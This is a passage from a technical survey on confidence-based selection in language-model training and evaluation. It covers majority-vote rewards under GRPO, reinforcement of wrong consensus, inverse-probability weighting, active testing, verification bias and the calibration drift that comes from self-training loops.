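Majority voting scores nine of the ten answers wrongly, so its noise is 0.9. The frequency reward's noise is only 0.58, because it gives the wrong answers less than full credit and the right ones more than none. Tan and colleagues prove that when the majority is wrong and the right answer is the second most common, the frequency reward is closer to the truth than majority voting. But after GRPO rescales the rewards, the frequency reward still makes the right answer less likely despite its lower noise, and it promotes the shared mistake almost as strongly as majority voting does.

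The skew is also easy to misread. Majority voting over-rewards six answers here and under-rewards three, so the ratio of under-rewarded to over-rewarded answers is 0.50. Subtracting the baseline of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, gives a skew of +0.07. That nominally indicates under-reward, even though twice as many answers are over-rewarded, because the vote mis-scores every right answer but only six of the seven wrong ones.

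Under GRPO, the most confident mistakes do not necessarily grow fastest. If all ten samples agree, every reward equals the average and the model does not change, so training neither strengthens nor corrects a unanimous mistake. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that GRPO magnifies the reward behind a weak majority. With a majority-vote reward, each sample of the winning answer gets +1.53 if that answer has 30% of the votes, but only +0.33 if it has 90%. GRPO can therefore quickly reinforce a wrong answer that has only a narrow plurality.

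### What happens when researchers change the rewards

Tan and colleagues tested which kind of reward error harms training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 arithmetic problems, which they generated themselves so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Starting from correct rewards, they flipped some at random to vary the noise, flipped more of one kind than the other to vary the skew, and tied rewards to the model's current predictions to vary the coupling.

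More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Tan and colleagues attribute this to over-reward adding a push towards wrong answers, whereas under-reward weakens the push towards right ones. Tighter coupling strengthened the correct update and improved the result when the majority answer was right, but it strengthened the incorrect update when the majority was wrong.

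They then ran ordinary majority-vote training on the same problems and repaired some of its rewards with the answer key.

| Repair to the majority-vote rewards | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

Repairing 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as repairing every under-reward. The ten-answer example shows why. Repairing all the under-rewards gives the three right answers a reward of 1, but the six wrong ones still get 1, so the model learns to produce both. Repairing all the over-rewards instead gives every answer 0, so GRPO makes no update from the question. The 96.0% is therefore effectively the result of dropping every question the majority gets wrong. On these problems, the model could learn nearly everything it needed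 from the questions where its vote was right, as long as the others did not interfere.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same test on three Qwen3 models, using mathematics problems. Training on majority-vote pseudo-labels improved performance at first and then quickly reduced it, while masking the wrong pseudo-labels kept performance stable. Pseudo-label accuracy kept falling before the sharp decline in performance, as one would expect if each round's errors contributed to the next round's. Masking requires the correct answers, so neither experiment shows how to run a pipeline without labels. But in both, changing only the rewards changed the outcome, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between confidence and error.

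Tan and colleagues' results also show that majority-vote training can eliminate right answers that lose the vote. The arithmetic model's average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. Training with correct rewards raised the two figures to 93.2% and 95.5%, so the loss is not an inevitable effect of reinforcement learning.

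*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this loss of right answers under a wrong consensus, which leaves later rounds with few right answers to reinforce. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) also reports that even a loop that checks its answers by running code has no direct way to correct an error if the model hardly ever samples the right answer.

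### When wrong votes do little harm

Defenders of confidence selection can accept that coupling strengthens errors but point out that it also helps wherever the majority is right. If the majority is right on most questions, the helpful updates may well outweigh the harmful ones. Tan and colleagues' own model gained 16 points of average accuracy from uncorrected majority votes.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, go further and argue that a wrong vote on a question may do little harm even to the model's answer to that question. Each training step sums the updates from many questions and applies the result to one set of parameters. They measured steps with 64 to 128 questions and found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The harm then depends on whether the errors on different questions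 push the model in the same direction. If they don't, they largely cancel out in a large batch, while the correct updates add up.

They tested this by comparing the direction of the update from various rewards with the direction of the update from correct answers. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The estimates below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training, and can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

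| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward (%) | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped by response length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Vote weighted by the model's computed confidence | 23.3 | 0.975 |

The two sets of flipped rewards contain the same number of errors, but only errors that follow a common rule turn the update away from the right direction. The confidence-weighted vote falls slightly short, and INTUITOR, which rewards each response directly for its computed confidence, does worse at 0.902. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to a preference for confident answers that applies to every question and so doesn't cancel. Their defence is therefore stronger for agreement than for other kinds of computed confidence.

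Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This appears to contradict He and colleagues' finding that training mostly entrenches the first answer, but they trained on one problem at a time, so training on other problems could not correct the mistake.

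He and colleagues also found that errors do not always spread to other problems. When they trained the model on each of six problems for which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it still went from wrong to right on two other problems. The test was favourable, however, because the model had also corrected its answers to these two problems when it trained on them directly.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge limits to their claim. Their training runs were short and used one model. Voted rewards raised majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, but rewards based on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Over the nine steps they examined, errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. They expect errors to stop cancelling out where the same misconception affects many questions, or where a pipeline returns to the same questions until their errors add up. The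 second condition describes a loop that reselects from a fixed pool in every round.

It may also explain part of the gap between their results and those of Tan and colleagues. A model that misapplies an arithmetic rule will make the same kind of mistake on thousands of problems, and the updates from those mistakes could easily point in a similar direction. Comparing the update directions on the arithmetic problems would show whether they do. Factual questions may be different, since practice on questions about other rivers gives a model no obvious way to learn that Baghdad lies on the Tigris.

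The average accuracy of confident answers is not enough to show whether a particular pipeline confirms its model's errors. One would also need to know whether the confident errors have a common cause, and whether they gain confidence faster than the right answers from one round to the next. Measuring this requires known correct answers for some of the items the selector accepted and some it rejected. It also requires a matched control that trains on a random selection of the same size, to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training repeatedly on the model's own output.

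## Evaluation sets chosen by confidence, and the statistics that correct them

Checking both the answers a selector accepted and the ones it rejected requires human labels, so someone has to choose which items to label. Under the third view of confidence selection, confidence may affect an item's chance of being labelled but must never reduce it to zero. Long before language models existed, survey statisticians worked out how to get an unbiased estimate from a random sample that favours some items.

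These statistics correct a measurement, such as a model's accuracy. They don't stop training from strengthening a mistake.

### One model, four scores

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions. It has high confidence in 800 answers, of which 90% are right, and low confidence in the other 200, of which 40% are right. Its true accuracy is 80% (720 + 80 right answers out of 1,000), but the team testing it doesn't know this. The score they report depends on how they use the model's confidence.

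| What the team does | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only the low-confidence answers | 40% |
| Drops the low-confidence answers and labels the rest | 90% |
| Labels the low-confidence answers and counts the rest as right | 88% |
| Labels everything | 80% |

The 88% figure is the easiest to believe, since it covers all 1,000 questions and uses 200 human labels. A team implicitly assumes this accuracy when it sends doubtful items to people and accepts the others. The figure is 8 points too high because it counts 80 confident mistakes that nobody checked as correct answers.

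Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that testing a model on its least certain items tends to overstate its error, and more so when the model is overconfident. Two equally accurate models could therefore get different scores because one is more overconfident.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Now let the team label all 200 low-confidence answers and a random 80 of the high-confidence ones. The inclusion probabilities are 1 and 0.1. On average 72 of the 80 will be right, so the plain average over the 280 labels is about 54%. Inverse-probability weighting instead counts each labelled answer $1/\pi_i$ times, where $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability:

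$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the labelled set, $N$ is the number of items in the whole test, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each labelled high-confidence answer counts ten times, for itself and for nine unlabelled answers. The expected estimate is (720 + 80)/1,000, or 80%.

An item with an inclusion probability of 0.1 appears in one sample in ten and is given a weight of ten when it does, so it counts once on average over all possible samples. This reasoning doesn't depend on the confidence scores, so it holds whether the model's confidence is stated or computed, and even if that confidence is uninformative.

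An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. If 76 of the 80 high-confidence answers happened to be right, the team would report 84%. The standard error measures how far off the estimate typically is, and it depends on how the team divides its labels. The four designs below are all unbiased and use 280 labels each.

| Design | High-confidence labels | Low-confidence labels | Standard error (points) |
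|---|---|---|---|
| All of the low group, a tenth of the high group | 80 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Plain random sample | about 224 | about 56 | 2.0 |
| Random sample within each group, in proportion to its size | 224 | 56 | 1.8 |
| Best split | 199 | 81 | 1.7 |

The design that concentrates on doubtful answers is the worst of the four. A plain random sample of about 200 items would be just as precise, so the team has effectively wasted 80 labels. The design is imprecise because 80 labeled answers have to represent 800, while the low-confidence group gets more labels than it needs.

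In 1934 Jerzy Neyman published the rule for the best split, which is to give each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. For right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share that are right. This is 0.49 for the low-confidence group and 0.30 for the high-confidence group, so a low-confidence answer should be only about 1.6 times as likely to get a label as a high-confidence one. The team's design made it ten times as likely, which would be the best split only if about 99.8% of the high-confidence answers were right.

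The team would have to know the 90% and the 40% to calculate the best split, but those are the figures it is trying to find. It can get most of the gain by sampling each group in proportion to its size, which requires only the groups themselves.

### Combining predictions with a labelled correction

A team can also keep the flawed 88% estimate and measure its error. The estimate counts every high-confidence answer as right, which gives 880 right answers. Among the 80 high-confidence answers the team checks, about 8 are wrong. Each checked answer represents ten high-confidence answers, so the team subtracts 80 from 880 and gets about 800, or 80%.

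In general, let $f_i$ be a prediction of $y_i$ that is available for every item, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if item $i$ gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i + (y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

where $n$ is the total number of items. The predictions can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the labelled items correct them on average. Better predictions leave less to correct and so reduce the standard error.

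Adding predictions to weighting helps most when each item is independently selected at random for labeling. Suppose each high-confidence answer has a one-in-ten chance of being labeled, and the team labels every low-confidence answer. Weighting alone then has a standard error of about 8.0 points, because the number of high-confidence labels varies between samples and extra labels raise the estimated number of right answers. Predicting that every high-confidence answer is right cuts the standard error to 2.7 points, and giving each a 0.9 probability of being right cuts it to 2.5.

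Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, examine what happens when a model's uncertainty sets the inclusion probabilities and the uncertainty is wrong. The variance of the estimate above is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\bigl(Y-f(X)\bigr)^2\right]$$

where $X$ is an item and $Y$ its true label. The variance becomes very large if an item has a large prediction error and a small chance of selection. A confident mistake has both of these properties. The errors most likely to pass a confidence filter are therefore also the ones that make a confidence-based sample unreliable.

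In one test, researchers estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew survey taken after an election. A model trained on a small dataset predicted each person's answer, and its computed confidence determined whom to survey. Choosing people this way gave less precise estimates than surveying them uniformly at random.

Their remedy mixes the two designs:

$$\pi^{(\rho)} = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\,\pi^{\text{unif}}$$

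At $\rho = 0$ the sample follows confidence, and at $\rho = 1$ it is uniform. In the example of 1,000 questions, the best mixture lies about 83% of the way from the team's ten-to-one design to uniform sampling. In the Pew test, a mixture that Li and colleagues chose from estimated errors beat both pure designs. They prove that the best mixture is never worse than either pure design, but only for large samples and with a consistent estimate of where the model errs. When that estimate may be wrong, they choose the mixture that does best under the worst plausible error, which moves the design closer to uniform.

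### A test with stated confidence

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of estimator using a model's stated confidence. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label texts for politeness, stance on global warming or political leaning. In a second prompt, they gave the model the text and its own label and asked for the probability that the label was correct.

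The researchers began human labelling without assuming anything about how good these probabilities were. As labels came in, they trained a small separate model to predict GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence, and sampled further texts in proportion to the square root of the predicted squared error. They updated this error predictor about every 50 or 100 labels. The sampling rule therefore kept changing in response to labels on the texts it had selected, but this caused no bias because the researchers knew each text's inclusion probability when they drew it.

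For an average, such as the share of left-leaning articles, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat H_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{H_i - \lambda \hat H_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $\hat H_i$ is GPT-4o's label, $H_i$ is the human one and $S$ is the set of texts that people labelled. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on GPT-4o. At 0 it ignores the model's labels, and at 1 it uses them fully. The researchers set it to minimise the estimated variance.

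The table gives results with 500 human labels. The gain is the increase in effective sample size over human labels alone, so a gain of 30% means the estimate is as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. Coverage is the share of 90% confidence intervals that contain the value calculated from the full set of human labels, and should be about 90%.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven (%) | Gain, uniform sampling with GPT-4o's labels (%) | Coverage, GPT-4o's labels alone (%) |
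|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 30 | −17 | 52 |
| Link between "we" and politeness | 319 | −8 | 69 |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that warming is a serious concern | 103 | 14 | 0 |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30 | 21 | 2 |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64 | 61 | 90 |

The correction worked: the confidence-driven intervals had coverage of 91% to 97%. GPT-4o's labels alone failed badly in four of the five cases. On global warming, they gave the wrong direction for the relationship, although GPT-4o agreed with people most on that task. Labels that are fairly accurate for individual texts can therefore still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

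It is much less clear that stated confidence produced the gains. The uniform-sampling comparison fixes $\lambda$ at 1, so it differs from the confidence-driven method both in how it chooses texts and in how much it relies on GPT-4o. For the two politeness quantities, the sampling probabilities also depended on how much each text influenced the regression, which may explain much of the 319% gain.

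Gligorić and colleagues also added random noise to the stated confidence in the global-warming task. Without noise, the gain in this test was 43%, well below the 103% in the main results for the same budget. With so much noise that confidence barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones, the gain was still 41%, compared with −3% for uniform sampling. The researchers attribute this to the choice of $\lambda$. If they are right, nearly all of the gain in this test came from using the model's labels more cautiously rather than from knowing which labels it was unsure of.

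They say that researchers using the method must control which texts people label, and that the texts must still represent the population of interest. The second requirement fails if the texts change over time.

### Active testing

Active testing applies the same principle to evaluating a model one label at a time, with each new label able to influence which item comes next. The usual estimator is LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. If the team draws $M$ items from a pool of $N$ without returning any, the estimated error is

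$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the model's loss on the $m$-th item, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $q_m$ is the probability of drawing that item at that step. Uniform sampling would give the item the probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, and if $q_m$ equals $u_m$ at every step, every weight is 1. An item's weight is below 1 if the rule makes it more likely to be drawn than uniform sampling would, and above 1 if the rule makes it less likely.

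For the 1,000 questions, a team could draw items in proportion to their expected error, which is 0.6 in the low-confidence group and 0.1 in the high-confidence group. With a budget of 280 labels, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.52 if it is low-confidence and 1.72 if it is high-confidence. The factor $(N-M)/(N-m)$ moves the weights towards 1 as the budget grows, because labeling the whole pool leaves no sampling bias to correct.

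Kossen and colleagues evaluated active testing on image classifiers, using computed confidence. The ideal rule draws items in proportion to their true loss, which nobody knows in advance, so a model called a surrogate predicts it. Using the model under test as the surrogate takes the least compute, but Kossen and colleagues advise against relying on it. For one classifier trained on 250 pictures of clothing, choosing test items by its own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. Using a random forest as the surrogate, a much simpler kind of model that combines many decision trees, gave the best estimates.

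A different model helps because it doesn't make all of the tested model's confident mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the classifier's own uncertainty understated the loss on some of these mistakes by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks caught most of these cases. Active testing with such groups as surrogates needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

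Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, extended active testing to text classification with the open models Llama 2 and Gemma 3. Each surrogate received only a few labelled examples in its prompt and was not updated afterwards. Across four datasets and four set-ups of Llama 2, active testing reduced the median estimation error by 32% relative to random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times as large. They computed the confidence and estimated log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than accuracy does.

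The method failed in one case, on film reviews, when the large Llama model served as both the surrogate and the model under test. Wrong labels in the dataset caused the failure. Of the 136 reviews on which the model had most confidently contradicted the label, 67% were mislabelled, and the failure disappeared once the researchers removed all 136. But the remaining third were apparently labelled correctly, so removing them also discarded real mistakes that the model had made confidently. A team that cleans its test set this way without checking the labels would again be using the model's confidence to select its test data.

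Language models that write longer answers are harder to test this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE to such answers, using two kinds of confidence computed from a smaller surrogate. On four benchmarks with 100 labels each, neither version beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about an item and the tested model is not, the item is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is.

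They therefore returned to sampling within groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts questions into five groups by semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The number of labels for group $h$ is

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ is the surrogate's average agreement with itself. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

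The square root in this formula is at most 0.5 and the added constant is 0.75, so no question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to get a label as any other, apart from rounding. The method still works with sampling this close to uniform, and much of its gain probably comes from the grouping. Grouping also accounted for most of the gain in the 1,000-question example, where it reduced the standard error from 2.0 to 1.8 points and the best split reduced it only a little further, to 1.7.

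### Why a hard threshold breaks all of these estimators

With a hard threshold, nobody labels any high-confidence item. The group's inclusion probability is then 0, and its weight would be 1/0.

Inverse-probability weighting gives 8% if it is applied to the 1,000 questions anyway, because the sum includes only the 80 right answers in the low group. The prediction-plus-correction estimate stays at 88%, because no answers in the high group are labeled and mistakes there can't be detected. LURE also fails, because it is unbiased only if every remaining item has a nonzero chance of being drawn.

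No formula can recover the model's true accuracy from these labels alone, because none of them come from the high-confidence group. If the model got only 60% of the high-confidence answers right, its true accuracy would be 56%, but the team would collect the same 200 labels as before. The team could tell the two cases apart only by assuming something about the high-confidence group, such as that the model's confidence is calibrated.

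A tiny chance of selection meets the mathematical requirement but doesn't give a useful estimate. If the team labels 1% of the high group, eight answers represent 800, and each mistake among them moves the estimate by 10 points. The standard error is about 8.4 points. Kossen and colleagues prevent this by giving every item at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

### When a precise estimate is still wrong

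Some efficient estimators use confidence as evidence about accuracy as well as to guide sampling. This can bring back the bias that random selection was meant to remove. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) examines one such Bayesian method for image and text classifiers. The method groups items by the classifier's predictions and computed confidence, and also uses confidence to set its initial assumption about each group's accuracy. Labels gradually override this assumption.

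On CIFAR-100, the Bayesian method's typical error with 20 labels was 8.9 points, slightly better than the 9.8 for random sampling. With 80 labels it was worse, at 7.4 points against 5.0. Random sampling's error is mostly chance and shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas nearly all of the Bayesian method's error at 80 labels was bias. On the other four classifier datasets, the Bayesian method was still more accurate at 80 labels, so it can be worth using despite its bias.

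Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual ways of judging such estimators hide this trade-off. Root mean squared error combines bias and random error in one number, so an estimator can score well while being consistently wrong by a small amount. A significance test for bias, by contrast, rejects very precise estimators for trivial biases. The two criteria favoured different estimators in 22 of the 30 settings they compared. Half of the 30 settings used a language model and a version of the method that doesn't rely on confidence for its starting assumption.

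They propose setting a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and accepting an estimator only if

$$|\text{bias}| + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} < \varepsilon$$

where $K$ is the number of repeated trials, $s$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and $t$ is a critical value from the t-distribution. One has to know the true accuracy to calculate the bias, so this is a way to choose between methods on a fully labelled dataset before using one on a new dataset. Their results also don't count against LURE or inverse-probability weighting, which they did not test.

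### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have dealt with the same problem for decades under the name verification bias. Patients who screen positive usually get a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, but those who screen negative often don't. A study based on the biopsies will then miss most of the disease that the screening test failed to detect.

In the 1,000-question example, low confidence can be treated as a positive test for a wrong answer. The model made 200 mistakes, 120 in the low group and 80 in the high group, so low confidence detects 60% of them. A team that checks only the low group finds 120 mistakes and concludes that low confidence detects 100%. If it also checks a random tenth of the high group but forgets the weights, it finds 120 and 8 mistakes and calculates 94%. Counting each high-group mistake ten times gives 120 and 80, and the correct 60%. The bias therefore distorts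 the team's view of the confidence score as well as of the model, making the score look better at detecting mistakes than it is.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published essentially this correction for diagnostic tests in 1983. It relies on the assumption that, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to do a biopsy doesn't depend on whether they have the disease. Choosing patients at random guarantees this, but a doctor's judgement doesn't, nor does an annotator's choice to check an answer that looks odd.

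Prostate cancer screening shows how many cases a threshold can miss. For years, doctors generally recommended a biopsy when a man's blood level of a protein called PSA exceeded 4.0 nanograms per millilitre. In 2004, Ian Thompson and colleagues reported on 2,950 men who had never exceeded that level but had a biopsy anyway at the end of a prevention trial. About 15% had prostate cancer. Ordinary biopsy records could not have revealed this, because doctors did not usually biopsy men below the threshold.

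### How a biased score becomes a loop

A biased accuracy score can change which answers are checked next, even if the model never changes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a true accuracy of 80%. A team checks the 200 least confident answers, finds that 80 are right, and counts the other 800 as right, so reported accuracy is 88%. The team lowers the confidence threshold for checking whenever reported accuracy is above 85%, so next it checks only the 100 least confident answers. If 30 of those are right, reported accuracy rises to 93%, and the team lowers the threshold again. Once the team checks nothing, reported accuracy is 100%, although true accuracy is still 80%.

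Testing only on low-confidence questions can similarly lead a team to choose the worse model. For example, the team might test a new candidate only on the 200 questions where the current model has low confidence. The candidate gets 55% of them right and the current model gets 40%, so the team adopts the candidate. On the other 800 questions, however, the candidate gets 80% right and the old model 90%, so overall accuracy drops from 80% to 75%. The team then uses the candidate's confidence to choose the next test set. If the candidate is confident in its new mistakes, that test also excludes them, and the next candidate gets no credit for fixing them.

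A random tenth of the high-confidence group, properly weighted, would show the 5-point drop on average but not reliably, because the standard error of the difference is between about 2.5 and 4.6 points, depending on whether the two models make mistakes on the same questions. A plain random sample or the best split would make this comparison more precise by putting more labels in the high-confidence group.

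The team can score a later model on the same labeled sample with the same weights, because the inclusion probabilities depend only on how the team drew the items. The scores become biased once the team trains on those labels or uses them to choose among many models. If ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten independent scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Weighting doesn't correct this bias, and only freshly drawn items give an unbiased score for the selected model. Audit samples apply this idea to successive rounds of training.

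These loops are calculated from invented numbers. The evaluation experiments by Kossen and colleagues, Berrada and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each estimate a fixed model's performance, and Gligorić and colleagues also keep the model fixed while they collect labels. These experiments show that the corrections can work within one evaluation, but they don't measure how far a biased score drifts over several. Berrada and colleagues cite work by Yu, Shi and Yu (2024) that builds active testing into a model's training, where one could measure that drift.

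## What repeated training on its own answers does to a model's confidence

Unlike active testing and the other evaluation methods, a self-training loop replaces the model every round. Each new model scores the next batch of answers, so the scores may gradually stop separating right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence scores can deteriorate in two ways. The model may become more confident in all its answers, which matters mainly when selection uses a fixed threshold, or wrong answers may rank higher relative to correct ones, which harms any method of selecting by confidence.

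### Why exact samples change nothing on average

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the answers in the training set. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$, and trains on an answer drawn from exactly that distribution. The answer pushes the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$. Sumit and colleagues average this push over all the answers the model might have drawn:

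$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Likely answers come up more often than unlikely ones, but training on each likely answer changes the model less. For the model that gives the Euphrates 60% and the Tigris 40%, let $z$ be the log-odds of the Euphrates. Training on "Euphrates" raises $z$ by 0.4 and training on "Tigris" lowers it by 0.6, so the average change is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

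The model can still change, because a finite sample is never perfectly balanced and the optimiser adds noise. But self-training alone does not push the model steadily towards higher confidence. If a loop does sharpen a model, some other part of the pipeline must be causing it.

The same algebra covers selection. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that the selector keeps answer $y$, and hold the selector fixed during the training step. The average push becomes

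$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y w(y)\,p_\theta(y)$$

The sum on the right is the share of the model's answers that the selector keeps, so a small training step makes the model produce more answers of the kind the selector keeps. If the selector keeps a random half, $w$ is the same for every answer and the push is still zero. Keeping correct answers raises accuracy, while keeping confident answers makes the model produce confident answers more often and raises accuracy only to the extent that those answers are correct.

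### How common pipelines upset the balance

Most pipelines don't draw exact samples. They commonly use top-p sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Sumit and colleagues used 0.95. At that setting, a model that gives "Euphrates" 96% and "Tigris" 4% never writes "Tigris". Each "Euphrates" raises the log-odds by 0.04, and no "Tigris" lowers them. At 60% and 40%, both answers stay in the group and the increases and decreases still balance, so truncation mainly raises a model's confidence where it is already high.

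This can reinforce itself, because a sharper model gives more tokens a probability above 95%. The sampler had only one token to choose from at 73% of the steps at the start of the experiment, and at 90% after five rounds.

Training on the same answer twice makes a model more confident, on average, than training on it once. Suppose the model draws "Euphrates" and one training step raises its probability from 60% to 69%. A second pass raises it to 75%, even though the recorded answer is no longer a sample from the current model. Had the model drawn "Tigris", the two passes would have raised that answer from 40% to 55% and then to 66%. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and is zero when one option has all of the probability. Averaged over both possible draws, it falls by 4% after one pass and by 12% after two.

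Confidence filtering removes the answers that would have offset the rise in the model's confidence. A filter that requires a probability of at least 0.5 drops every "Tigris", so the average push on the log-odds is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ instead of 0.

Training a model on its own answers can also help when it shifts the model away from its original distribution. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, using an altered temperature and truncation. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without checking whether they worked. The share of problems in a coding benchmark that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model did not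 simply settle on one solution per problem. Changing the original model's temperature without any training gave a single-attempt rate of at most 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, only one token makes sense, and unlikely tokens can only do harm. At others, such as the start of a function, several continuations could lead to a working program. No single temperature suits both, but training on truncated samples can cut the unlikely tokens at the first kind of position and keep several options open at the second. The experiment covered only one round of training on one kind of task, and it measured correctness, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model also became surer of the programs it got wrong.

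### Five rounds on a small model

In each round, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write one answer to each of 3,000 factual questions, then fine-tuned it on all 3,000 answers for two passes. They tested every version of the model on the same 600 multiple-choice exam questions, none of which appeared in training. They computed confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, after removing the model's general preference for some letters over others.

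The original model was already 96% confident on average, so it had almost no room to become more overconfident, and ordinary ECE rose by only 0.015 over five rounds. The researchers therefore measured the change from a calibrated start. They fitted a temperature to the original model, applied the same temperature to the final model, and subtracted the final model's accuracy from its average confidence on questions not used for the fit. They call the result calibration drift. A positive value means the model has become overconfident relative to its calibrated start.

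| Measure (average of three runs) | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy in the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, and in each run the change in AUROC was within the noise, but the model was about 5 points too confident. This partly supports the defenders of filtering, since the overall ranking was nearly as good after five rounds of training on unchecked answers as it had been before.

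The last row matters more for a selector. Among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth of the test, the number of mistakes rose from 16 to 24. For a selector that keeps this fifth, the ratio $k_+/k_-$ fell from nearly 5 to about 3. AUROC barely reflected this change. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically clear drop in all three runs.

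The researchers then removed the two departures from exact sampling. They tracked the entropy of the answers the model generated for training and calculated what share of it remained from one round to the next.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one run) | 85.6% |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 88.1% |
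| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling (one run) | 100.3% |

The standard loop lost 60% of the entropy over four rounds, while one pass over exact samples lost none, as the derivation predicts. One pass over all the answers preserved more entropy than two passes over half of them, even though both take the same number of training steps, so repeating answers reduces entropy beyond the effect of the extra training.

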